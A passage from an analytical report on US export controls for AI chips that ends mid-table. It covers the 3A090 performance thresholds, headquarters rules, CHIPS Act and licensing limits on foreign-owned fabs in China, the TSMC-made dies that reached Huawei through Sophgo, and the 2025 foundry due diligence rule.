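A lower tier, 3A090.b, covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could send these chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. Both tiers excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempted most gaming hardware.

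For the A100, M is 156 at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its die area is 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The table uses the published specifications of three Nvidia chips. The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
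| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |

The A100 is slightly above both limits in 3A090.a, so BIS had probably used it as the benchmark. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b would have applied, and its density is under 3.2. Nvidia reached these figures by disabling most of the computing units on an H100 die, while the area of the whole die still counted in the density calculation. BIS had removed its limit on the speed of links between chips, and neither formula included memory speed, so the H20 could keep the H100's 900 GB/s links and use faster memory. The US government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

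BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, and together they would do the work of the original. But their density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover them. To bring the density below 5.92 at the same TPP, each chip would need more than 668 mm² of silicon instead of about 204 mm².

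The density limit capped the computing power that a Chinese customer could get from each wafer. A chip with a performance density just under 5.92 provides less than a third of the H100's computing power per square millimetre.

Neither tier of the cap covered chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density. With the H100's technology, such a chip would measure about 82 mm², and ten of them would match one H100. Dies of that size also yield well. The rule did not prevent a buyer from packaging and connecting all ten and supplying each with memory, although doing so is expensive and slows the work.

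### Where the customer has its headquarters

The 2022 rule covered chips going to China, so a Chinese company could try to have them delivered elsewhere. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to every destination in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, which brought in much of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS would presume approval for most of these destinations, since its main concern was that chips might be sent on to China.

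BIS also applied the control worldwide to any customer that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company had its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS had extended the 2022 controls to Macau in January 2023. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence to receive H100s for a data centre there, and BIS would not presume approval. The test applied to any purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user in the transaction, so a foundry had to check more than the company that placed the order.

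The headquarters test can be hard to apply because ownership can be hard to trace. A company may have Chinese founders and investors, do its engineering in Shanghai and have its registered head office in another country. BIS asked for comments on how to define a headquarters and whether suppliers could get the information they needed to apply the test. The test meant that a foundry had to investigate who controlled its customer as well as what the customer had designed.

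### What a foundry could know about a chip

Performance limits work well for a seller of finished accelerators such as Nvidia, which knows how fast its chips run and decides what to disable. A foundry knows the process node and can get the exact die area from the layout files, but performance density also depends on total processing performance (TPP). TPP varies with clock speed, which the customer can set later. Biren's figures assumed one gigahertz, and SemiAnalysis considered the ease of changing the clock speed a major flaw in the 2022 rule.

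The customer also decides which parts of the die to disable and how many dies to put in a package. For example, the H100 and H20 use the same die design, but the H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368. The rule applied to unfinished wafers as well as finished chips, so the foundry had to classify the product before some of these decisions had taken effect.

BIS's guidance still left foundries dependent on what their customers told them. Under the 2022 rule, a chip's performance was the highest figure that its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. That works for a chip already on sale, but when a designer places its first order, the brochure may not exist yet, and the designer will be the one to write it. BIS also published a model certificate that companies could use to tell one another whether an item would fall under the foreign direct product rule if it went to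 China. The certificate was optional, and a foundry that obtained one still had to make its own enquiries.

In 2023 BIS added five "red flags", warning signs that a supplier must resolve before going ahead. Four dealt mainly with customers that might be making advanced chips or supercomputers. The other gave foundries measurable criteria. It applied if a foundry knew that it was using an advanced node to make a product for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

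The definition of an advanced node covered logic processes that used non-planar transistors or were 16/14nm or newer, flash storage chips with at least 128 layers, and DRAM (ordinary working memory) with a half-pitch of 18nm or less. Half-pitch is half the spacing between repeated lines. BIS had set these limits in 2022 to identify the Chinese fabs that needed a licence to buy American equipment.

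A foundry could estimate the number of transistors on a chip by multiplying the die area by the node's maximum transistor density. TSMC's 7nm process fits about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so an A100-sized die could have up to 75 billion. The actual A100 has 54 billion, because no design packs every part of the die that tightly. If the estimate exceeded 50 billion, the foundry could run standard design software on the layout file to get a closer count.

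This worked well for chips like the A100 but poorly for the smaller chips that the density limit was meant to cover. Half an A100, for example, would have a TPP of 2,496 and a density of 6.0, which would put it in 3A090.a, but it would have only 27 billion transistors, so the red flag would not apply. The foundry would still need a licence if it knew the chip's performance, but the transistor count would not prompt it to ask about that.

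A customer could also split its product into several dies. The foundry had to add up the transistors across the dies it made only if it knew they would share a package, and it could ignore dies from other foundries. If a red flag appeared, BIS encouraged the foundry to try to resolve it before applying for a licence, by establishing that the chip was below the limits. BIS suggested asking the customer for more information.

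A foundry could tell from the specification sheet whether a chip exceeded the performance limits, provided the designer was honest. A dishonest designer could understate the clock speed, conceal the second die or order on behalf of someone else, and the foundry would find little evidence of this in the layout file. BIS asked the industry to suggest better warning signs. While the 2023 rule was in force, TSMC made dies for the Chinese designer Sophgo that ended up with Huawei.

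## Limits on foreign-owned fabs in China, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule also restricted the machines going into fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones. TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing, Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. All four fabs depend on American equipment. The United States has mostly tried to let them keep running while limiting how far they can grow or improve. It does this partly through conditions on subsidies for plants in America and partly through equipment permits.

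### The four fabs

None of the four makes AI accelerators, but three make memory, which AI data centres use in large amounts. NAND flash keeps data without power and is used in the solid-state drives that store training data and finished models. Manufacturers build its storage cells in layers, and adding layers lets each chip hold more data at a lower cost. DRAM is faster but loses its data when the power is off, and HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies.

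Samsung, the world's largest NAND supplier, makes about 40% of its NAND in Xi'an, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. SK Hynix's Dalian fab, bought from Intel, is the only one that makes chips for its American subsidiary, Solidigm. Press reports have commonly put Wuxi's share of SK Hynix's DRAM at around 40%. TSMC depends much less on Nanjing, which accounts for 2.4% to 3% of its business, according to estimates cited by Particle News, a news aggregator.

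| Fab | Product | Technology in 2026 | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | About 200 layers, moving to 286 | About 40% of Samsung's NAND |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 192 layers, moving to 240 or more | All of Solidigm's NAND |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 10nm-class (half-pitch of 10 to 19 nm) | Around 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic | 28nm and 16nm | About 3% of TSMC's business |

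A long stoppage at Xi'an would probably raise the price of data-centre storage worldwide. The effect on accelerators would be less direct, because Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea. But if SK Hynix lost Wuxi, it would have to decide how much of its Korean capacity to move from HBM to ordinary DRAM.

### Conditions on CHIPS Act subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip plants in the United States. In return, a company agrees not to materially expand its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years from the date of the award. *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), extends the ban to the other members of the company's corporate group. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all received final awards in late 2024, so their limits run until late 2034.

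The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the subsidy programme, explains the caps in NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

- An existing fab may add up to 5% to its capacity over the whole ten years.
- An existing fab that makes older ("legacy") chips may add up to 10%.
- A company may not build a new fab, unless it makes legacy chips mainly for the local market.

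The eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* defines legacy logic chips as 28nm or older. Memory chips count as legacy if they fall short of the advanced-node limits in the 2022 export rule (18nm for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND). Chips with non-planar transistors never qualify. Nanjing's 28nm production therefore counts as legacy, but its 16nm production does not. The NAND from Xi'an and Dalian doesn't count either, because it is well past the 128-layer limit.

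A new legacy fab "mainly" serves its host country if customers there use at least 85% of its output by value. Companies wanted to count chips by where they first shipped them, because they often cannot tell where the chips go next. NIST rejected this in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), because a chip sold to a Chinese phone maker may leave China inside a phone. Companies must instead trace their chips to the country where people finally use them.

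NIST's final rule counts growth in a fab's capacity only if it comes from adding a cleanroom (the filtered space where a fab processes wafers), a production line or other physical space, and it measures that growth in wafers per year. The first draft could have treated new equipment as expansion, and companies objected that every fab has to replace machines regularly to stay competitive.

A company can therefore modernise a Chinese fab considerably without using any of its 5% allowance. Suppose a NAND fab moves from 200 layers to 286 and processes the same number of wafers. If storage rises in proportion to the layers, the fab produces 43% more storage, but its capacity under the rule has not changed. NIST rejected requests for a higher cap on the same grounds, saying that 5% left enough room for ordinary upgrades.

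A company must notify the Commerce Department before it makes a significant expansion. If the company exceeds the limits, even slightly, the department can recover the entire award or accept an agreement that reduces the security risk. The Act is stricter about joint research and technology licensing with Chinese organisations in sensitive fields, and a company that knowingly engages in prohibited work of either kind must repay the entire award.

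These conditions apply only to companies that take the money. They also do not give anyone permission to ship a machine to China, because BIS regulates those shipments.

### Equipment permits

The October 2022 licence requirement for equipment going to advanced fabs in China made no general exception for foreign owners. BIS instead gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix temporary authorisations so that their fabs could keep receiving equipment.

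In October 2023 BIS replaced the Korean companies' temporary authorisations with validated end-user status, a general authorisation that lets suppliers ship approved goods to a named facility without applying for licences. The programme dates from 2007, and SK Hynix's Wuxi fab had been on the list since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an fab since 2013. The new rule (Federal Register, 2023) widened their lists of approved goods to everything subject to US export law that they needed to make DRAM at Wuxi or NAND at Xi'an, except EUV equipment and its parts, software and technology. The status had no expiry date.

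The EUV exception mattered more for Wuxi, because DRAM makers use EUV for their newest generations and NAND makers do not. Otherwise the companies could import any number of American machines, as long as the fabs served civilian purposes. BIS said it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

TrendForce's *US to End TSMC Nanjing Waiver by End-2025* (2025) notes that TSMC's Nanjing fab received the status in 2024. In its annual report for that year, TSMC called the authorisation "permanent" but warned investors that the US government might still end it.

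On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw validated end-user status from the fabs in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, with effect from 31 December. The formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), lists Dalian under Intel's name, although Intel had finished selling the fab to SK Hynix earlier that year. The notice does not mention TSMC, but its Nanjing fab also lost the status on 31 December, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

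BIS said it intended to grant licences for what the companies needed to operate their existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. It expected 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would take 495 hours in total to fill in, or about half an hour each. The estimate excludes the time a fab might spend waiting for a part.

BIS eventually gave each company annual licences for 2026 instead of making suppliers apply for every shipment. TSMC said in a statement carried by Business Recorder that the licence for its Nanjing fab allows suppliers to send controlled goods without individual licences. SK Hynix's licence covers only certain equipment and limits the quantity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). The company now has to estimate a year's needs in advance and negotiate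 them with BIS.

The subsidy conditions restrict floor space but allow better machines, which the licensing policy restricts even when they would only replace old ones.

### Washington's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) calls the old status a "Biden-era loophole" and says that requiring licences puts its holders on a par with their competitors. The fairness argument is reasonable for American companies. Micron does not make memory wafers in China, so it gained nothing from an exemption that helped its two largest rivals produce there. There is also a security argument, because each advanced machine adds to the capacity on Chinese soil, and engineers who learn to run it can later work for a Chinese company.

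In 2023, before the withdrawal, South Korea's government asked the Commerce Department to reconsider the definition of material expansion and not to burden companies that were investing in America. After the August 2025 announcement, its trade ministry stressed that stable production at the Chinese fabs mattered to the global supply chain. Taiwan had less at stake, and its economy ministry did not expect the change to harm the competitiveness of Taiwanese industry, though it accepted that the Nanjing fab's operations would become less predictable.

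China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) condemned the withdrawal as selfish. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes how Chinese state media have since tried to use the dispute to separate Seoul from Washington. Lee accepts that Beijing has its own motives but thinks the complaint has some merit, because the United States imposes heavy costs on the same companies whose investment it wants.

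Samsung and SK Hynix have warned mostly about competition. Executives at both companies have said publicly that geopolitical tension is undermining their Chinese operations. Their main rival in China is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese NAND maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2022. YMTC had 38.5% of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% for the whole of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia published in The Straits Times. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%.

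The two Korean companies together lost 5.5 percentage points while YMTC gained 10.5, so about half of YMTC's gain came from other suppliers. Chinese customers also have their own reasons to buy from a Chinese company. The controls probably helped YMTC, but the figures do not show by how much.

### Upgrades despite the policy

Both Korean companies are upgrading their Chinese fabs anyway. Samsung is converting its Xi'an fab to 286-layer NAND and aims to process 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. SK Hynix wants to make chips with 240 layers or more at Dalian. One source said the company had permission for up to 240 layers and might ask to do research there on chips with more than 300. In *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, Wang (2026) expects both companies to spend more on equipment for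 their Chinese NAND fabs through 2027.

This is hard to reconcile with a policy of refusing upgrades. Samsung said its work complied with US export rules and that it was not expanding capacity or building new facilities. That would satisfy the subsidy conditions, but BIS had also said it would not license technology upgrades. When reporters asked which approvals it had given, BIS only referred them to its 2025 statement. It may have licensed some upgrades quietly, or the companies may be relying on machines they imported before the status ended. The reported ceiling of 240 layers suggests that officials have allowed at least some improvement.

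*Chips War update*, a blog post by kdwalmsley, cites an August 2026 Reuters report that both companies were evaluating machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, in case the United States tightened its controls. Both denied having tested AMEC's machines in their Chinese fabs. If they switched, American toolmakers would lose sales and the licences would constrain the companies less.

### Dalian, New York and the licences for 2027

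In 2023 SK Hynix finished a second fab building at Dalian, called Mod B, but installed only some of the machines because the memory market had slumped. By 2026 the market had recovered, and Solidigm applied for a licence to install the rest. NAND prices had risen sevenfold since mid-2023, according to a TechInsights analyst in The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*.

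Solidigm was also planning two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York, at a cost of about $45 billion. It made them conditional on the Dalian licence because it wanted income from the Chinese fab to help pay for the American ones. SK Hynix argued that it would only be installing machines in an existing cleanroom. The subsidy rule gives this argument some support, since it lets the Commerce Department record an unfinished fab at its designed capacity. But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, held that the United States would not allow more American tools for upgrades or expansion. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports nearly ten meetings between Solidigm and the department from late August to early November, but no formal refusal.

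Solidigm withdrew from the New York site in early December. The governor's office blamed the Trump administration for failing to remove obstacles to the project. A source quoted in The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York* said a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed to the decision. Prices fell in November, and the market researcher TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. The missing licence was clearly an obstacle, but Solidigm might have postponed the project even with the licence.

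The licence for Mod B is separate from the one that Dalian needs to keep its existing lines running in 2027, which SK Hynix was still negotiating in early November. By 5 December, neither BIS nor any of the three companies had announced a 2027 licence for any of the four fabs. BIS issued Dalian's 2026 licence only in December 2025, and TSMC announced Nanjing's after the old status had expired, so the lack of an announcement does not necessarily signal a problem.

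Some lawmakers in Congress want to add the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale and servicing of key chipmaking equipment in China, to the annual defence bill. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang's return lifts Korean chip shares* warns that the ban could affect the Korean fabs there too. A servicing ban would hurt them more than the present limits on new machines, because a fab cannot run for long without maintaining its equipment.

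## How TSMC-made AI chips reached Huawei, 2023 and 2024

US officials knew who was making what at the foreign-owned fabs in China, but had a harder time telling who TSMC's fabs in Taiwan were making chips for. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made probably between two and three million AI processor dies that ended up with Huawei, which had officially lost access to TSMC in 2020. The orders apparently came from Sophgo, a small Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines.

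### The teardown

BIS officials met TSMC executives in mid-October 2024 to discuss, among other things, whether distributors might be giving China access to restricted technology, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The news site The Information then reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made phone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC replied on 18 October that it had a "robust and comprehensive" system for monitoring its exports, according to the Taipei Times.

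Physical evidence became public four days later. heise online's *Surprise* describes how the research firm TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down its processor. TechInsights concluded that the processor was an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's main AI chips, and that TSMC had made the die. Huawei said it had "never launched the 910B chip", which did not explain the processor on the card.

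Within a week, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who connected the die to Sophgo. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) summarises their account that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC identical to the one in the 910B, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report as proof.

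TSMC confirmed part of this in its annual report for 2024, saying it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted organisation. It named neither the customer nor the organisation.

Some observers doubted that anyone could have fooled TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* repeats an earlier account that TSMC had discovered Huawei's plan and refused the work, and argues that Huawei could not have passed off such a complex product as an intermediary's design. But part of that complexity comes from combining a processor die with an input/output die and stacks of memory. A customer that ordered only the processor die would have revealed much less of the product to TSMC.

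Later teardowns removed most of the doubt about who made the dies. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, which uses two such dies per chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC did not dispute that it had made them but, according to Notebookcheck, said the die was the one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not a newer product.

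Sophgo's role is less certain. In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a Huawei "front company" that ordered the chips as if they were for its own products. This matches what Reuters' sources said, but little public evidence shows how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei or who at Sophgo knew where they were going.

### Why the order got through

TSMC has not published which checks it made on Sophgo. US rules already required TSMC to ask whether Huawei was involved, compare the chip with the performance limits and resolve any red flags. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so a search of it for Sophgo's name would have found nothing.

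In its annual report for 2025, TSMC gives two reasons why such checks can fail. It knows little about where its customers' chips end up, and it may be unable to verify the performance figures that determine whether a chip needs a licence. TSMC did not give the second reason in the previous year's report.

The dimensions of the Ascend die show how much depended on the customer's word. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from a Washington think tank, gives its area as 665.61 mm². Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip of that size escaped both control tiers only if its total processing performance (TPP) was below about

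3.2 × 665.61 ≈ 2,130

A customer could have declared a figure just under this, and TSMC could not have rejected it based on die area, because Nvidia's H20 has a larger die and only a slightly higher TPP. Any orders placed before the 2023 rule faced the weaker 2022 test.

Another possible warning was the red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The die could have held 61 billion transistors at the maximum density of TSMC's 7nm process, which should have prompted a closer count. But at the actual density of Nvidia's A100, also made at 7nm, it would have had 44 billion, so an honest count might have put it below the limit. Two such dies together, as in the 910C, would easily have exceeded the limit, but TSMC could have counted them together only if it had known that they would share a package.

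TechSpot argues that TSMC should have been suspicious when Sophgo, a small company known mostly for its mining connections, ordered an expensive AI chiplet (a die meant to be combined with others). The criticism is fair, especially as the orders grew into the millions. TSMC had also worked on a 7nm Ascend chip for Huawei before the 2020 cut-off, so it may have had an older layout to compare with Sophgo's. It is not public whether TSMC tried this, or whether the two designs were similar enough for a comparison to help.

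### How many dies Huawei obtained

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number of chips matching Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives a figure of more than 2.9 million.

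A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so the last column of the table is the number of dies divided by two and multiplied by 0.75.

| Estimate | Dies | Basis | Working 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | Over 2 million | Unnamed government officials | About 750,000 |
| Heim, April 2025 | Nearly 3 million | Research on Chinese AI chips | About 1.1 million |
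| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Over 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis's own production data | About 1.1 million |

Members of Congress have repeated the higher figure without adding evidence for it. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) attributes the figure of "nearly three million chips" to the Reuters story. The committee's 2026 letter, citing SemiAnalysis, says TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo.

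Sophgo's $500 million allows a rough check of the die estimates. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. Assuming TSMC charged about $10,000 for a 7nm wafer, the money bought about 50,000 wafers, or about 4 million candidate dies. Two million good dies would then mean a yield of about 50%, and 2.9 million would mean about 72%.

Both yields are plausible. CSIS says that about 41.5% of Nvidia's 7nm dies came out free of defects in 2020. For a die the size of the A100's, this implies about 0.107 defects per cm². At the same rate, the smaller Ascend die would have a yield of

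e^(−0.107 × 6.66) ≈ 49%

TSMC had three more years to reduce defects, and Huawei could also have used some imperfect dies, so the higher estimates are plausible. But the check is too imprecise to show which estimate is right, because a small change in the assumed wafer price changes the result by hundreds of thousands of dies.

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to use the TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, so memory probably did not stop Huawei from using the dies. CSIS reached a similar conclusion from what its sources said about Huawei's stockpile.

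CSIS also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found the 910C about 60% as fast as Nvidia's H100 at inference (running a finished model). At that speed, 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs could handle as much inference as roughly 450,000 to 650,000 H100s. DeepSeek considered the 910C unattractive for training new models. Huawei also used many of the dies in 910Bs, and Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026.

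### The November 2024 letter

In November 2024, BIS acted against other Chinese designers without waiting for a new regulation. It sent TSMC a letter imposing a licence requirement, which US export rules allow it to do for a single company. Reuters reported that the letter covered chips made on 7nm or newer processes for AI accelerators and graphics processors going to China, and that TSMC told the affected customers it would suspend shipments from 11 November.

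Unlike the 2023 rule, the letter identified chips by process node and use, without a performance threshold. A Chinese designer could no longer keep using TSMC by declaring a low TPP. Designers whose chips really were below the 2023 limits also lost access, unless TSMC obtained a licence for their orders.

The halt exempted phone processors and chips on nodes older than 7nm. According to Patel and colleagues, Xiaomi and Oppo still used TSMC for their phone processors in September 2025. Patel and colleagues see a drawback: when TSMC makes phone chips for Chinese companies, SMIC has more capacity for Huawei's AI chips. But extending the halt to phones would have taken far more business from TSMC and hurt companies with no known part in the diversion.

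The letter was addressed to TSMC, so it did not bind Samsung, which also offers 7nm manufacturing to outside customers. Trade publications reported that Samsung had sent Chinese customers a similar notice, but there is less evidence for this than for TSMC's halt. Samsung's memory business was selling as much as it could. Patel and colleagues say it shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month after the US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, before the controls were enforced.

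BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. The same week, it issued a rule requiring foundries to treat advanced chips as restricted unless the designer passed certain checks. According to Reuters reporter Alper, the rule was a response to the Sophgo case.

TSMC has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns, according to the House committee's 2026 letter. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei nevertheless continued to get network switches and a 5nm data-centre processor from TSMC through shell companies. Neither TSMC nor BIS has confirmed this.

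### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Its two unnamed sources said the Commerce Department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo (The Japan Times, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, then the nominee to run BIS, had told senators in February that the reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern" (Claims Journal, 2025).

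The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $500 million worth of wafers would give a maximum of $1 billion. That matches the possible fine Reuters reported, but the match is not strong evidence for either number, because SemiAnalysis published its $500 million figure about a week after the Reuters story and mentioned the fine in the same passage.

Being deceived would not necessarily protect TSMC. It might help under the Huawei rule, which depends on what the supplier knew about Huawei's involvement. But TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, and under the performance rule, shipping the dies to China required a licence if they exceeded the limits, whatever Sophgo had declared. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report for 2025 that it could be in violation if a customer's product turns out to be controlled.

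No fine or settlement with TSMC appears to have become public by early December 2026. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined", and Notebookcheck later treated the $1 billion fine as a fact, but this was wrong, at least at the time. In February 2026 BIS fined the American toolmaker Applied Materials $252.5 million, which *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (Evertiq, 2026) describes as the second-highest BIS penalty ever. The highest was the $300 million that Seagate, an American maker of hard disks, paid in 2023, so BIS could not have fined TSMC $1 billion by February 2026. TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it was still answering the authorities' requests, and it listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. The House committee still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

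Recent cases suggest a wide range for any eventual fine. Applied Materials paid the maximum, twice the value of its shipments. Seagate paid about 27% of the value of the disks it had sold to Huawei. The German company Bosch voluntarily reported its sales to Huawei and paid half their value, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). These ratios would put a fine on $500 million at $1 billion, about $136 million or $250 million. TSMC also reported the diversion itself, but BIS gives full credit for a voluntary disclosure only if the government did not already know. The public timeline does not show whether TSMC's notice came first.

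## The rule that made foundries vet chip designers, January 2025

TSMC had to judge Sophgo's chips largely by what Sophgo told it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry must now treat any logic chip made at an advanced node as a controlled AI chip unless the foundry or another company that BIS trusts confirms that it is not one. BIS published the rule on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

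### Why BIS stopped relying on the designer's word

BIS had set the 2023 red flag too high, at 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the performance thresholds, and foundries could not use the red flag to catch those. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have a packaging company combine it with others into a product far over the threshold.

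Foundries that did the packaging themselves also had trouble determining a chip's performance. BIS understood that some contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse its customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. BIS therefore looked for facts that someone other than the designer could check. A foundry always knows which process node it is using, and together with the company that packages the chip, it can establish roughly how many transistors the finished package contains.

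The rule does not name Sophgo, but BIS wrote that the risk of designers misstating performance was "not hypothetical" and that Chinese buyers had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

The rule applies when a foundry or an OSAT wants to export, re-export or transfer a logic chip made at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. The company must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer made it for data centres. Without the data-centre presumption, a customer could have avoided the control by calling a slower product a gaming chip.

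A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- An approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that the chip is not in 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is under a transistor limit.
- An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

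Among customers, only approved or authorized designers can vouch for their own chips. Companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there cannot become either, so a Chinese designer has to rely on the packager's transistor count, and declaring a low TPP no longer helps it.

Nvidia's H20, for example, uses the H100's die, which has 80 billion transistors, so a packager could not clear it by its transistor count. Because Nvidia is an approved designer, its datasheet is enough to show that the chip is not in 3A090.a. A Chinese designer with an identical chip would have no way to overcome the presumption.

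An attestation removes only the presumption. A chip that reaches the 3A090.a thresholds is still controlled, however few transistors it has.

If a foundry cannot overcome the presumption, it must follow the same licensing rules as for an H100. BIS applied this requirement to every destination through a companion rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that companies were then unsure which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid. The uncertainty did not help Chinese customers, because the older licence requirement for China remained in force.

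The presumption does not apply to complete computers and servers, or to designers, distributors and anyone else who sells chips later in the supply chain. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry ships a chip to its designer or to an OSAT.

### The transistor limits

The limit is 30 billion transistors per package. For packages without HBM, it rises in later years.

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
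|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion (BIS gave no higher figure) |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The missing figure for 2028 is probably a mistake, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is unlikely to have wanted the limit to fall for one year. BIS also accidentally left 3A090.a out of the table of licence requirements in the January text, and fixed this in February with a correction under the same title. But the correction repeated a more confusing error. Under a literal reading of one paragraph, foundries must presume that chips *below* the limit are AI chips. BIS's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding", which is clearly what it meant.

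As under the 2023 red flag, companies can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the highest transistor density the process allows. If a package contains several advanced-node logic dies, the company adds up their counts. It leaves out memory dies and logic dies made on older planar processes.

The rule does not list densities. WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, has estimated about 29 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 16nm process, 91 million for 7nm and 138 million for 5nm. At 7nm, the largest die under the limit would then be

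30,000 million ÷ 91 million per mm² ≈ 330 mm²

| TSMC process | Density (millions per mm²) | Largest die under 30 billion | Largest die under 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
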